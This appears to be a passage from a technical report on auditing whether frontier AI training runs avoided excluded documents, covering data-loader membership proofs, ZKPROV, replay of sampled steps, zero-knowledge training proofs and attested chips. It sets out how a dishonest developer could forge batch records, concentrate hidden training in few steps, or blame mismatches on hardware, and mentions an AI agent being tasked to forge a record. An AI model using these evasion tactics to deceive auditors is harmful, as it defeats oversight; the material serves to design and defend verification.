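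Looking up the tokens directly, as rows of a table, would avoid the hashing but require a commitment to every token. Xia and colleagues cite a software prover that takes 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to 2^28 numbers and prove a statement about them. The corpus would fill about 56,000 batches of that size, which would take 300 days at that speed. This is only a rough indication because other commitment schemes are much faster, but it gives no reason to expect direct lookup to take less computation than hashing.

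A packing proof hashes the corpus twice, once as documents and once as sequences. At 780,000 hash calls per second, this takes about 56 days, plus the time for the rolling hash.

These estimates assume that measured speeds carry over to a much larger and more complicated proof, and Xia and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They made four engineering changes to an existing prover, each meant to speed it up, but the total time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0 because slowdowns in some parts offset speedups in others.

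### What the hashes stand for

The first two methods prove facts about labels. For example, when the batch record lists positions, any list of whole numbers from 1 to 1,831,054,687 passes the membership check, however the trainer chose them, because each number is the position of some leaf.

Using hashes instead of positions makes little difference here. A trainer could fill the tree with random 32-byte strings that have no text behind them, and every path and lookup would verify. The token proof rules this out because the trainer must know sequences that hash to the leaves. But it doesn't establish what the accelerators read, so a trainer could use one data loader for the proofs and another for training and still pass all three checks.

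A prover that Xia and colleagues modified for their tests had a similar gap. Its code didn't tie the model's weight values to the statement it proved, so a proof still verified after someone altered the weights.

The best place to connect the tokens to the leaf hashes is the point where the model trains on them. This requires far less work than hashing the whole corpus, because the trainer only has to do it for the steps that an auditor examines. A batch of 2,048 sequences takes about 2.1 million Poseidon2 calls, or a little under three seconds at the benchmark speed, so checking a thousand steps would take about 45 minutes. The auditor still needs separate evidence that the weight update used those tokens.

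### Compared with proving the gradients

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 26 trillion constraints. Over 99% of them check multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Merkle paths account for less than 0.1%.

Those paths mostly connect intermediate results of the computation to earlier commitments, so the share for batch membership is smaller still. The table uses the paper's constraint counts for the first four rows as well as the last, although it describes a larger model than the running example:

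| What the proof covers | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Membership of one batch of 2,048 entries | 3.1 million |
| Hashing the tokens of that batch | 160 million |
| Membership of every entry in the run | 2.7 trillion |
| Hashing every token in the run | 140 trillion |
| One training step of the 405-billion-parameter model | 26 trillion |

The membership paths for one batch account for about one eight-millionth of the constraints in the proof of a training step. The paths for the entire run take about a tenth as many constraints as proving one step, and hashing all 15 trillion tokens takes the same number as proving five or six steps. The step proof is this small only because it spot-checks 4,605 entries of each matrix product. Checking every entry would take about 5.5 million trillion constraints. Even with spot-checking, proving all 894,000 steps would cost about $12.5 billion at the paper's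 price of roughly $14,000 per step.

Measurements of working systems show the same imbalance. Xia and colleagues timed proofs of a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step took 38 seconds with a 64-token input and 253 seconds with a 2,048-token input, which is 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running the step.

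Most of that time went to recomputing the model's intermediate values in a finite field, committing to those values and the weights, and performing lookups. The lookups are for functions such as the exponentials in attention and don't involve training data. A trainer that already proves updates has no financial reason to leave out the membership proof, and one that finds update proofs too expensive can still afford to prove membership.

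### Choosing a method

Publishing the salted hashes is the right choice for most trainers. It needs little computing and no new cryptography that could contain bugs, and anyone can repeat the check years later. A trainer worried about competitors can give the lists to an auditor in confidence.

A hidden-order proof makes sense when the trainer wants to convince the public and treats its data schedule as a trade secret. A permutation check or logUp can cover a whole run. Merkle paths are enough for occasional checks on single steps, and they take well under a second to prove.

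Hashing every token inside the proof is worth the extra month only if some other claim depends on the text, such as a packing proof that the auditor can't replace with a rerun. To show whether excluded documents reached training, the trainer would do better to spend the money on proving or replaying more steps.

Lookup arguments that prepare the table in advance, such as cq, would help little here. Their trusted setup has to be at least as large as the table, which has 1.83 billion rows, but the largest commonly reused setups cover only about 2^28 rows, or 268 million. The trainer would have to organise a new setup ceremony or split the corpus into seven tables and prepare each one. Proofs for individual steps would be much shorter, but that would matter only if the auditor wanted to keep a separate proof for each of the 894,000 steps.

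## What an auditor may conclude from the data-loader proof alone

A data-loader proof compares the leaf hashes under the corpus root with the hashes in the batch record. It uses no weights, gradients or measurements from the chips, so a trainer could change any of those and the proof would still verify. It therefore does not establish the last three of the five premises needed to conclude that excluded documents never reached training.

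### Three premises the proof leaves open

Premise 3 is that the recorded entries are what the accelerators consumed. The proof still verifies if a dishonest trainer makes this false by using a second data loader. It also verifies if an engineer makes it false by accident, for example by attaching the recording code to an early stage of the loader when a later stage mixes in text from another source, which the record then omits.

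Premise 4 is that the accelerators consumed nothing else. A record can be accurate in every entry and still be incomplete, and the missing part could be small. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, which would fill only about 18 steps of the running example. A trainer who wanted to restore the knowledge might need more, but even a hundred times as much would add only 0.2% to the run.

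One truthful entry is enough to show that a run used a document, but to show that it didn't, the trainer needs a complete record, and a membership proof can't establish that the record is complete. Liu and Sharma criticise the statistical test of Choi and colleagues on similar grounds, because a model can fit the declared data unusually well at the expected times and still have learned from undeclared data. In their experiments, the test could not reliably detect added data.

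Premise 5, that the released weights are the result, remains unproven because the record needn't contain a hash of any weights. A trainer could attach the same record and proof to two different models, or to a model trained before the corpus existed. An auditor who holds the released weights might have nothing in the record to compare them with.

### Why a dishonest trainer can always pass

The trainer writes the batch record and can produce one that passes for any corpus with at least one leaf, whatever the accelerators did. If the auditor checks only membership, the trainer can list leaf 1 at every position. If the auditor also requires a single pass in an order fixed by a seed, the trainer can compute the permutation and list the leaves in that order.

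In the running example, a trainer that already has the corpus tree can forge the whole record in about half an hour on one processor core, without training anything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that "without an independent witness, all commitments are trainer-produced", so a trainer can fabricate consistent commitments for computations that never happened. They say the hashes a trainer publishes before training are "a signed declaration of intent" until something ties them to physical work.

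A stricter ordering rule doesn't help an auditor tell an honest trainer from a dishonest one. When a public seed fixes the order and each entry is a leaf position, both write identical records if they have the same corpus.

Bayes' rule gives the effect on an auditor's beliefs:

*odds of honesty after the proof = odds before × P(valid proof | honest) / P(valid proof | dishonest)*

An honest trainer and a dishonest one would both almost certainly produce a valid proof, so the proof barely changes the odds. An auditor who thought honesty seven times as likely as deception beforehand should still think it about seven times as likely afterwards. The dishonest trainer never has to prove anything false, so it doesn't matter that the chance of a false membership proof is only one in 2^92.

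If anything, the ratio could fall slightly below 1. An honest trainer's record comes from a real loader, where crashes and unreadable files may cause a check to fail, while a forger can write a perfect record with a short script.

The trainer's willingness to publish a record is separate evidence that counts somewhat in its favour, because a company that is hiding something might refuse for fear of a leak or legal trouble. This evidence is weak because forging a record takes so little effort, and it disappears if a regulator requires every developer to publish one.

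Valid proofs can establish less than people assume in other areas of cryptographic auditing too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examined nine published schemes for certifying properties of models, such as accuracy and fairness, and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider who manipulates the training data. It warns that such certificates can create "a false sense of security".

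### Honest mistakes

The argument so far concerns deception. The proof is very good at catching honest mistakes if the loader that feeds the accelerators in production computes the record from the sequences it is about to send.

If a corpus is made by joining documents and cutting the stream into sequences, and the loader reads an outdated copy that still contains one excluded document, that document shifts all the later text. Nearly every sequence after it then differs from its committed version, and the proof would fail on a large share of the entries. Because the proof covers every entry, it would also fail if only one sequence in 1.83 billion were wrong. A replay audit that re-ran a random 1% of the steps would miss a fault confined to a single step 99% of the time.

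Suppose that, before seeing the proof, an auditor puts the chance of a clean run at 70%, the chance that a loading fault brought in other data at 20%, and the chance of deliberate deception at 10%. A valid proof rules out the loading fault, which raises the chance of a clean run to 87.5% and the chance of deception to 12.5%. The auditor should now be considerably more confident that the run was clean, but the odds of a clean run against deception are still seven to one.

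A record computed from a configuration file would miss faults in the loader, so the auditor should read the loading code and test it. For example, the auditor can ask the trainer to add a marked sequence that is not in the corpus to the loader's input files during a trial run. If the proof still passes, the record does not come from the data the loader reads. This test would not catch a dishonest trainer, who could use one loader for the trial and another for the real run.

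*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing from certification. In auditing, the guarantees assume that training was honest, and the provider may use them to find unintentional problems such as overfitting. In certification, the provider and verifier distrust each other, and the verifier can't rely on the provider to follow any prescribed training steps. A data-loader proof alone is useful for auditing in this sense but inadequate for certification.

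### A record that others can contradict

The record is more useful against dishonest trainers when other evidence exists, because it commits the trainer to an exact account before anyone knows what that evidence will be.

Suppose an engineer discovers at step 600,000 that the loader has been reading excluded documents since step 400,000. Without a published record, the company could repair the loader and tell nobody. If it has been publishing links of the hash chain from the production loader, it can't secretly change the entries for those 200,000 steps, though it can still disclose the problem or decline to produce the proof.

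A dishonest trainer has to start forging at the first step it wants to hide, before it knows which steps an auditor will examine, which employees will leave, or what new tests for training data researchers will invent in the next few years.

Suppose a former employee kept a copy of the batch from step 412,006. The auditor can ask the company to open the 2,048 entries for that step and compare them with the copy. If they differ, the company might say that the copy is fake or comes from another run, but the auditor can investigate either explanation. Without a record, the company would have made no claim about that step for the copy to contradict. A replay audit also needs an exact record, because it compares a recomputed step with what the company recorded.

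An auditor may also be able to check a batch record against the model that supposedly came from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests of whether one language model was trained independently of another, which need the training data of one of the two. For developers who won't disclose everything, the paper suggests using part of the training transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia documents. A batch record could supply this order, though the tests were designed for a different purpose.

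*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a dataset was absent from training. The test compares the probabilities that two models assign to the dataset's tokens. The models rank the tokens more similarly when neither has trained on the dataset than when one has. The test reliably ruled out membership for every dataset tried.

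To use this test on hazardous text, an auditor would need the excluded documents, access to the model's token probabilities and a comparison model not trained on those documents. The test works on whole datasets, so it might not detect a few stray pages. But its result, unlike that of the data-loader proof, depends on what the model learned, so it can provide some evidence of whether the trainer was honest.

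A precise record also makes it easier to hold the company to its claims. "We filter our training data" is hard to prove false because almost any filtering makes it true, whereas a claim that a particular leaf was the 37th sequence of step 412,006 is either true or false. In many countries it is an offence to knowingly give a regulator false information, and exact statements are easier for prosecutors to use than vague ones.

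The proof doesn't cover completeness, so the auditor should also ask the trainer to sign a statement that the record lists all training and that the released weights came from that training. Financial auditors routinely get similar signed letters from company managers but don't treat them as sufficient evidence by themselves.

A data-loader proof makes the trainer's declaration precise and consistent with its corpus, but someone else has to provide a separate check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a check: states report their own figures, and atmospheric science provides independent evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification regime.

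The argument from forgery is much weaker if an independent device or an attested enclave (a protected part of a chip that can prove which program it is running) writes the record. The trainer then can't simply invent entries, so a valid proof is more likely to come from an honest trainer than from a dishonest one, which supports premise 3. The amount of support depends on whether the device reads the data on its way to the accelerators or only receives a copy from the trainer's own program, since it can't record data that bypasses it.

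### Does ZKPROV close the gap?

*ZKPROV* claims to go further than a data-loader proof by giving statistical guarantees that a model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. If the claim holds, a trainer could tie its model to an approved corpus without proving every training step.

In the paper's example, a hospital lets a company fine-tune a model on patient records. The hospital builds a tree over its dataset and signs a short description that contains the root, some topic labels and an identifier. The company fine-tunes a base model with weights W₀ to get new weights W, and computes the difference ΔW. For each layer of the model, it derives a vector v by hashing random values that it chose when committing to the signature and the description. It multiplies the entries of ΔW by the matching entries of v and adds the results to get a single number, B.

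When a user sends a prompt, the company returns the model's response and a proof of four facts:

- the hospital's signature on the committed description is valid;
- the company derived v correctly, and B is the result of combining ΔW with v;
- ΔW equals W − W₀;
- a published hash matches the description, the prompt and the response.

None of these facts depends on how the company obtained W. Suppose a tiny layer has base weights (1, 2), and fine-tuning on the hospital's data would give (2, 4). The difference would be (1, 2), and with v = (2, 1), B would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the company trains on something else and gets (4, 7), the difference is (3, 5) and B is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Both proofs verify because the arithmetic is correct in both. The company hides B in a commitment, and even if B were visible, nobody could know its right value without repeating the training.

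A *ZKPROV* proof would therefore verify for a model that trained on excluded documents as well as the hospital's data, for one that never saw the hospital's data, and even for weights that the company picked at random.

The paper proves security for a narrower claim. Under its formal definition of soundness, a company cheats successfully only if the verifier accepts a proof containing a signature on a description the hospital never signed. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a company getting a genuine signature and then training on other data. The argument about random vectors shows only that the company can't substitute a different ΔW with the same B, not what data produced the weights.

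The paper also claims a property called dataset exposure binding, under which a valid proof implies that the authorised data influenced the model. Its main theorem includes this property, but the paper does not formally define what an attacker would have to do to break it. Even if the property held, it would not show that a developer had trained only on the filtered corpus, because authorised and hazardous data can both influence the same model.

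The scheme proves that the company holds a signed description of an approved dataset, so a company without that approval can't pass. As future work, the paper suggests combining the scheme with separate systems that prove correct training and correct responses, which would supply most of what is missing.

Leaving out the training also explains *ZKPROV*'s speed. The paper reports about 1.5 seconds on a laptop to produce a proof for 32 layers, while Xia and colleagues needed 38 seconds to prove a single step of low-rank fine-tuning. *ZKPROV*'s timings need some caution, because the three figures for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers match those for one, two and three datasets to a hundredth of a millisecond, and elsewhere the paper puts proof generation at 122 seconds.

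Adding a data-loader proof to *ZKPROV* would not give the auditor evidence that the recorded batches caused the weight difference. The data-loader proof only connects the batch record to the corpus, and *ZKPROV* only connects the weight difference to a number.

### Would proving the gradients settle it?

A critic might say that the trainer should prove the gradient computation instead of the data loader. An update proof would show that the new weights follow from the stated previous weights and the sequences behind the recorded hashes. At any step with such a proof, the trainer can't have recorded one batch and computed the recorded update from another, so premise 3 holds for that step.

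The other two premises remain unproven. An update proof takes the previous weights as given, so it doesn't show what text they were trained on. If the trainer proves steps separately, it can train on other data between them. Proving that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced would rule this out. Even then, the trainer could have started from weights already trained on excluded documents, continued training after the last proved step, or released a different model.

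*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about language-model training, prevents a trainer from substituting weights it hasn't committed to, changing the declared architecture or training objective, or claiming a test score that the committed weights don't reach. A model that had also trained on undeclared text could still satisfy all three conditions.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does link the steps, but it covers only pretraining of dense models, in which every weight helps process every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after pretraining, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The paper describes these as extensions that wouldn't require a redesign. It starts with pretraining because every later version of a model derives from a pretraining run and can't be verified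 unless that run can be.

Update proofs don't replace the data-loader proof either. Without a membership proof, an update proof shows that the model trained on a particular batch but is no evidence that the batch came from the retained corpus. Proving every update of a frontier run would also cost billions of dollars, so a trainer would realistically prove or replay only a sample of steps, while the membership proof covers them all. If the sampled steps match the record, the auditor has some reason to trust the rest of the record, and the membership proof shows that the rest contains only permitted sequences.

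### What the auditor may write

With a careless trainer, the auditor can draw a fairly strong conclusion after checking that the production loader writes the record:

*Every entry in the batch record is a sequence in the committed corpus. The production loader computed these entries from the data it sent to the accelerators, and we found no sign that a loading fault brought in other data during the recorded steps.*

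The auditor should not conclude from this proof alone that the model was never trained on the excluded documents. A company may, even by mistake, start the run from an old checkpoint or leave a fine-tuning stage out of the record. The auditor can draw that conclusion only after identifying the starting weights and every later stage of training, and checking that the record covers them.

A covert adversary, who cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught, calls for more caution. Such a trainer compares the gain from cheating with the probability of being caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. If getting caught would cost it fifty times what it gains, a 2% chance is enough to deter it. The data-loader proof doesn't raise that chance at all, but the published record may, if replay audits or informants could contradict it. The auditor may write:

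*The trainer published its batch record during training, and every entry is in the committed corpus. We have not confirmed that this record describes the data that produced the model.*

The auditor should name the evidence that could expose a false record, such as saved checkpoints or an independent log, and say whether anyone has examined it. The auditor should not call the training data "verified", because many readers would think the auditor had checked what the accelerators processed.

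With a trainer determined to deceive, the proof gives the auditor no reason to believe that excluded documents stayed out of training. The most the auditor may write is:

*The trainer has committed to a corpus and has produced a list whose entries all belong to it. The trainer could have produced the same list and the same proof without training on that corpus.*

The second sentence should appear next to the first, not in an appendix, because a reader who sees only that a cryptographic proof passed will probably assume too much. The auditor also shouldn't drop any other check because the proof passed. In the *Frontier AI Auditing* scheme, a data-loader proof alone fits the second level of assurance, which assumes no active deception.

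Auditors often won't know which kind of trainer they are dealing with. In that case, they should use the wording for the most dishonest kind they can't rule out.

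## Tying each recorded batch to the weight update

To connect the batch record to the model, the trainer has to record the state of training as well as the data. Write θ(t) for the weights before step t and s(t) for the optimiser state, which is everything the optimiser carries from one step to the next. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages of past gradients for every weight, so its state holds about twice as many numbers as the model. Write B(t) for the batch whose entries lie under the batch root r(t), and F for the program that performs one training step. The link for step t is:

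*θ(t+1), s(t+1) = F(θ(t), s(t), B(t))*

The record needs hashes of the weights and the optimiser state before and after each step. If it left out the optimiser state, a trainer could use excluded text to alter the optimiser's running averages at one step, which would then change the weights at the next. A replay of the second step from the altered averages would still match the recorded weights.

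The trainer also has to fix F in advance, because a program can contain hidden data. Liu and Sharma export the training step as a compiled program with no outside inputs, then hash it and measure its size. Three hundred million tokens take about 1.2 GB, far more than the code for a training step needs, so hiding that much text in the program would make it noticeably larger.

With these hashes, an auditor can recompute some steps or ask for cryptographic proofs of them. The auditor can also rely on chips that attest to what they ran, or test the finished model.

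### Replaying random steps

Jia and colleagues introduced an early version of replay auditing, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer saves its weights at intervals along with the data used in between, and the verifier reruns some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. Liu and Sharma consider the method impractical at scale because the trainer has to stream large chunks of weight updates frequently.

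Replaying whole intervals is also unlikely to catch a trainer who cheats in only a few of them. Suppose the trainer saves its weights every 100 steps and trains on excluded text for 18 steps in one interval. An auditor who replays 1% of the intervals has a 1% chance of picking that one. Replaying 1% of the steps, chosen individually at random, takes about the same amount of computing and gives each of the 18 steps a 1% chance of being picked.

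Liu and Sharma do choose single steps. Their attesting program runs beside the trainer's code and handles each step as follows:

1. It hashes the batch and takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state.
2. The trainer runs the step, and the program takes fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. A hash of everything recorded so far, mixed with a secret key, decides whether to replay the step. In the main tests this happens for 1% of steps.
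4. If it does, the program restores the earlier state and reruns the step on the recorded batch. It then compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

Whether a step is replayed depends on results already in the record, so the trainer can't limit its cheating to steps that won't be replayed. The replay runs on the trainer's own chips moments after the original step, so the auditor needs no accelerators.

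The fingerprint of the weights is a hash of a sketch, which the program computes by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. For example, if the random matrix has a single column, (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), and a row has three weights, changing one weight changes the product, but raising the first weight by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 leaves it the same. With l columns, an edit must change at least l + 1 weights in a row to stay hidden.

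A larger edit can still go undetected. If it doesn't show in the sketch, the replay catches it only if it altered the one weight that the program compares directly. The proven chance of catching such a step is the replay rate multiplied by the share of weights that must have changed, which can be tiny.

Ordinary training on excluded text wouldn't escape detection this way, because it also changes Adam's running averages, which the replay compares in full. The trainer would have to compute the correct optimiser state from the recorded batch, then separately change the weights in directions the sketch can't detect. Liu and Sharma tried such changes on a finished model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch detected every altered model they plotted. Their attack used only two sets of 64-token sequences, so a more extensive one might do better.

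The team tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest, split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the overhead comes from copying the optimiser state and writing the record, not from the replays. The two GPUs spent much of their time waiting for each other, which hid some of the copying time.

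All of this depends on the obfuscated attesting program, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge, copy or alter. It shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and the team describes its protection there as best-effort. They did no full professional security audit, but they gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to forge a valid record. It failed after eight hours. A well-funded company would have months and specialist help. The team's formal version replaces the obfuscated program with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which removes this assumption but runs more slowly.

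A trainer could also use a restart to hide a dishonest step. On learning that the step had been chosen for replay, the trainer could cut the power, go back to a checkpoint and redo it honestly. Rejecting every aborted run would prevent this, but a run with thousands of GPUs will crash many times for innocent reasons. The auditor could instead choose the steps later, using public randomness that appears after the trainer has published the relevant link of the chain. The trainer would then have to save enough state to rerun any step the auditor might choose.

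### How many steps to replay

Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and that a replay always exposes a bad step. One bad step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k bad steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is:

*P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

The table applies this to the running example, where each step trains on 16.8 million tokens.

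| Bad steps | Tokens in them | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 300 million | 2% | 17% | 85% |
| 180 | 3 billion | 16% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 460 | 7.7 billion | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At p = 1%, the trainer replays about 8,900 of the 894,000 steps. If 460 steps are bad, or 0.05% of the run, this is almost certain to catch at least one. If only 18 are bad, a 99% chance of catching at least one requires p to be about 23%, which means replaying about 200,000 steps and adding nearly a quarter to the computation.

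O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on as much biothreat-related text as eighteen steps hold. A trainer who wanted to restore the missing knowledge would therefore probably need more steps, which would make detection more likely. But a much larger model than theirs might learn faster from the same text.

Detection also depends on how the excluded text is spread across steps. The 18 bad steps hold 36,864 sequences. If the trainer instead hid one of these sequences in each of 36,864 batches, about 4% of all steps would be bad, and replaying 110 random steps would expose at least one 99% of the time. A sensible cheater would therefore pack the text into as few steps as possible. Liu and Sharma found near-certain detection of any amount large enough to poison a model, but their tests spread the altered sequences uniformly over the run. That arrangement is the easiest to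 catch, so their results don't carry over to a trainer who concentrates the excluded text in a few steps.

Even a 17% chance of detection would deter a covert adversary that stood to lose more than about six times what it could gain, but a trainer determined to deceive might accept that risk.

Replaying a step also requires the state from just before it, and saving that state at every step takes time and storage. If the trainer saves it only every N steps, the auditor has to rerun all the steps between the last saved state and the chosen one. Liu and Sharma give a formula for the best N. If saving the state takes 5% as long as a training step and p, the fraction of steps audited, is 1%, the trainer should save every third step, for a combined saving and rerunning overhead of about 2.7%. If the trainer saved only every 100 steps, rerunning the steps in between would take nearly half as much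 computing as the original run.

### Getting the same result twice

A replay is useful only if an honest rerun gives the same result, and ordinary GPU training doesn't guarantee that. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on which part finishes first.

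The auditor can accept small differences, but may then also accept an approximate forgery. Or the trainer can make the chips add numbers in a fixed order so that reruns match to the last bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much this slows training for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Steps took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192, the length in the running example. Nearly all the extra time went to computing gradients for attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

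Weight updates are harder to reproduce exactly for larger models because trainers often split single layers across several GPUs, which then have to add up partial results. NVIDIA's fast method for this isn't deterministic for messages over 128 MB, and the deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software for this operation but haven't built it.

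Liu and Sharma avoid most of these problems by immediately replaying on the same chips. In a small test run, the training loss was identical with and without their system. An auditor who reruns steps elsewhere needs the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer.

Faulty hardware can also make a replay fail when the trainer was honest. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 errors. If 120 steps of the running example contained such an error, an auditor replaying 1% of steps should expect about one mismatch caused by hardware. The auditor therefore can't treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating, and a trainer could blame a dishonest step on bad hardware.

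Replaying the steps on either side of a mismatch would help show whether it came from a hardware error or cheating. If 120 errors fall at random among 894,000 steps, the chance that any two land on neighbouring steps is under 2%, so consecutive mismatches probably have a cause other than chance. But a failing chip can produce several errors in a row, and a careful cheater would scatter the bad steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing hardware errors from cheating as an open problem.

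### Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps

A replay requires showing the weights and the data to a person or system the auditor trusts. A zero-knowledge proof of the step lets the trainer keep both secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a sample of steps this way, starting with a test at step 1.

After the trainer publishes its hash of the specification, data and starting weights, the auditor picks random positions in the corpus. The trainer assembles the sequences at those positions into a batch, runs one real training step on it, and proves that the sequences are at the stated positions under the corpus root and that the step followed the specification. The resulting weights become the first link of the public chain. The trainer couldn't have prepared the step beforehand because it didn't know which positions the auditor would pick.

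A test in which the auditor chooses the batch for step 1 confirms that the trainer has a working system that matches its specification, but it gives no information about step 2 or later. It also interferes slightly with the ordering rule. In the running example, the trainer would have to remove the auditor's 2,048 sequences from the permutation or use them twice.

For later steps, the trainer records a Merkle root for each of six intermediate results in every layer, such as the layer's input and output. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the seed that selects the steps to prove. To prove a matrix multiplication, the trainer opens randomly chosen entries of the result and shows that each follows from the committed inputs. If at least 1% of the result's entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 randomly chosen entries include none of the wrong ones is at most 0.99^4,605,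 or about one in 10^20.

Random checks are more likely to miss smaller errors. If the trainer swaps one sequence in a batch of 2,048, only about 0.05% of the values that enter the first layer are wrong, and 4,605 checks would miss them all about 10% of the time. About 9,400 checks would reduce this to 1%.

The larger problem is the number of steps. At the $14,000 per step given earlier, proving 1,000 steps costs about $14 million, and in the running example this would have only a 2% chance of catching at least one of the 18 bad steps. Proving 23% of the steps would cost about $2.8 billion. Replaying the same share only requires rerunning those steps, so replay is by far the better way to find a short burst of hidden training.

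Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a much smaller check for a trainer that uses more data than it declared. The auditor opens only the input to the first layer at random steps and checks that it came from the corpus. Seven openings would catch the trainer 99% of the time if it used twice the declared data, and 49 would do so if it used 10% more than declared. By the same arithmetic, catching 18 bad steps in the running example would take about 229,000 openings, which would cost at most $2.7 million at their upper price of $12 each.

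But the small check is easier to evade. A trainer could record a correct first-layer input, compute everything else from the excluded text and leave the mismatch in a later operation. One step of the 405-billion-parameter model contains about 2,600 matrix multiplications, counting the backward pass, and the trainer needs to falsify only one. An auditor who checks one operation per step would rarely pick the false one. The check therefore works against a careless or lazy trainer, but the auditor has to prove or replay whole steps to catch a determined one.

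The scheme also relies on evidence that the trainer doesn't control. In its stronger version, the auditor installs taps on the network cables between machines to hash the traffic, which includes gradients. When the trainer later reruns a step from the recorded batch, the rerun's traffic should match those hashes exactly. A record that was invented afterward or describes a different run would fail this test. In a weaker version, network cards with signed firmware do the hashing, so the auditor has to trust the card's manufacturer.

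Taps can't capture data that moves between chips inside one machine. To match traffic to the record, the auditor also needs a stable public description of how NVIDIA's communication software arranges gradients on the wire, and none exists. Both problems are open, as is building an auditable tap that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second.

Storage limits how long the auditor can wait before asking for proof of a step. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140 GB, so saving them at every step would take about 125 petabytes, even without the optimiser state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest dividing the run into windows of steps. The auditor commits to a seed before each window starts and reveals it after the trainer has frozen the record, and the trainer answers before deleting the saved weights. If the trainer can't open a chosen step, the auditor counts that as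 a failure and doesn't pick another. Otherwise a trainer could claim to have lost the data for any step it didn't want to prove.

The authors estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to training costs, mostly for determinism, and that a working prototype would take about three years. They have measured the determinism overhead and parts of the hashing, but nobody has built the full system. They write that no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the computation of gradients, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. They call such a proof the riskiest milestone in the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

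### Proving every step

If the trainer proves every step, the auditor doesn't have to rely on sampling, and even one bad step in 894,000 would fail the check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this. After each step, the trainer commits to the new weights and proves that the step was correct. Each proof also covers the proofs before it, so the auditor checks only the last one. That proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was.

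The difficulty is producing the proofs. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, each step on a batch of 16 images took 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, 894,000 steps would take one machine about 25 years. The running example has 70 billion parameters and batches of 2,048 sequences, so each step is roughly 900,000 times as large, even if a whole sequence counts as one image. If proving time grew in proportion, one step would take one machine about 26 years.

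zkDL, another system for image networks, proves an update for 10 million parameters in less than a second, according to Liu and Sharma. That is encouraging, but it is a result for a different kind of network and doesn't show how the method would perform on a large language model.

VeriLoRA comes closest to language-model scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that rate, 894,000 steps would take about seven years on one GPU, or hours on a large cluster. But each of those steps covers only one small batch. Xia and colleagues' figure of 253 seconds for a 2,048-token input to a 7-billion-parameter model is a better basis for an estimate. A batch in the running example holds 8,192 times as many tokens, so a step would take 24 GPU-days and the whole run would cost about $1 billion at $2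 per GPU-hour. That estimate is for low-rank training of a model a tenth the size of the one in the running example. Scaling it up by ten gives about $10 billion, close to the $12.5 billion estimated earlier.

Even a complete set of proofs would leave the trainer some influence, because each proof takes the random seed as given. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regression models on each of five datasets, changing only the seed. On the most sensitive dataset, 13.5% of the cases that a reference model had classified with some confidence received the opposite prediction under at least one seed. A trainer could therefore pick the seed that gave the result it wanted and still produce a valid proof of correct training. Deriving the seed from the corpus root and later public randomness, as described earlier, removes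 most of this freedom.

### Chips that attest to what they trained on

An attested chip could tie each recorded batch to the weight update without replays or proofs. When it loads a program, it hashes the code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program that outside experts have reviewed. If that program hashes each batch and then trains on it, the signed output links the recorded batch to the update.

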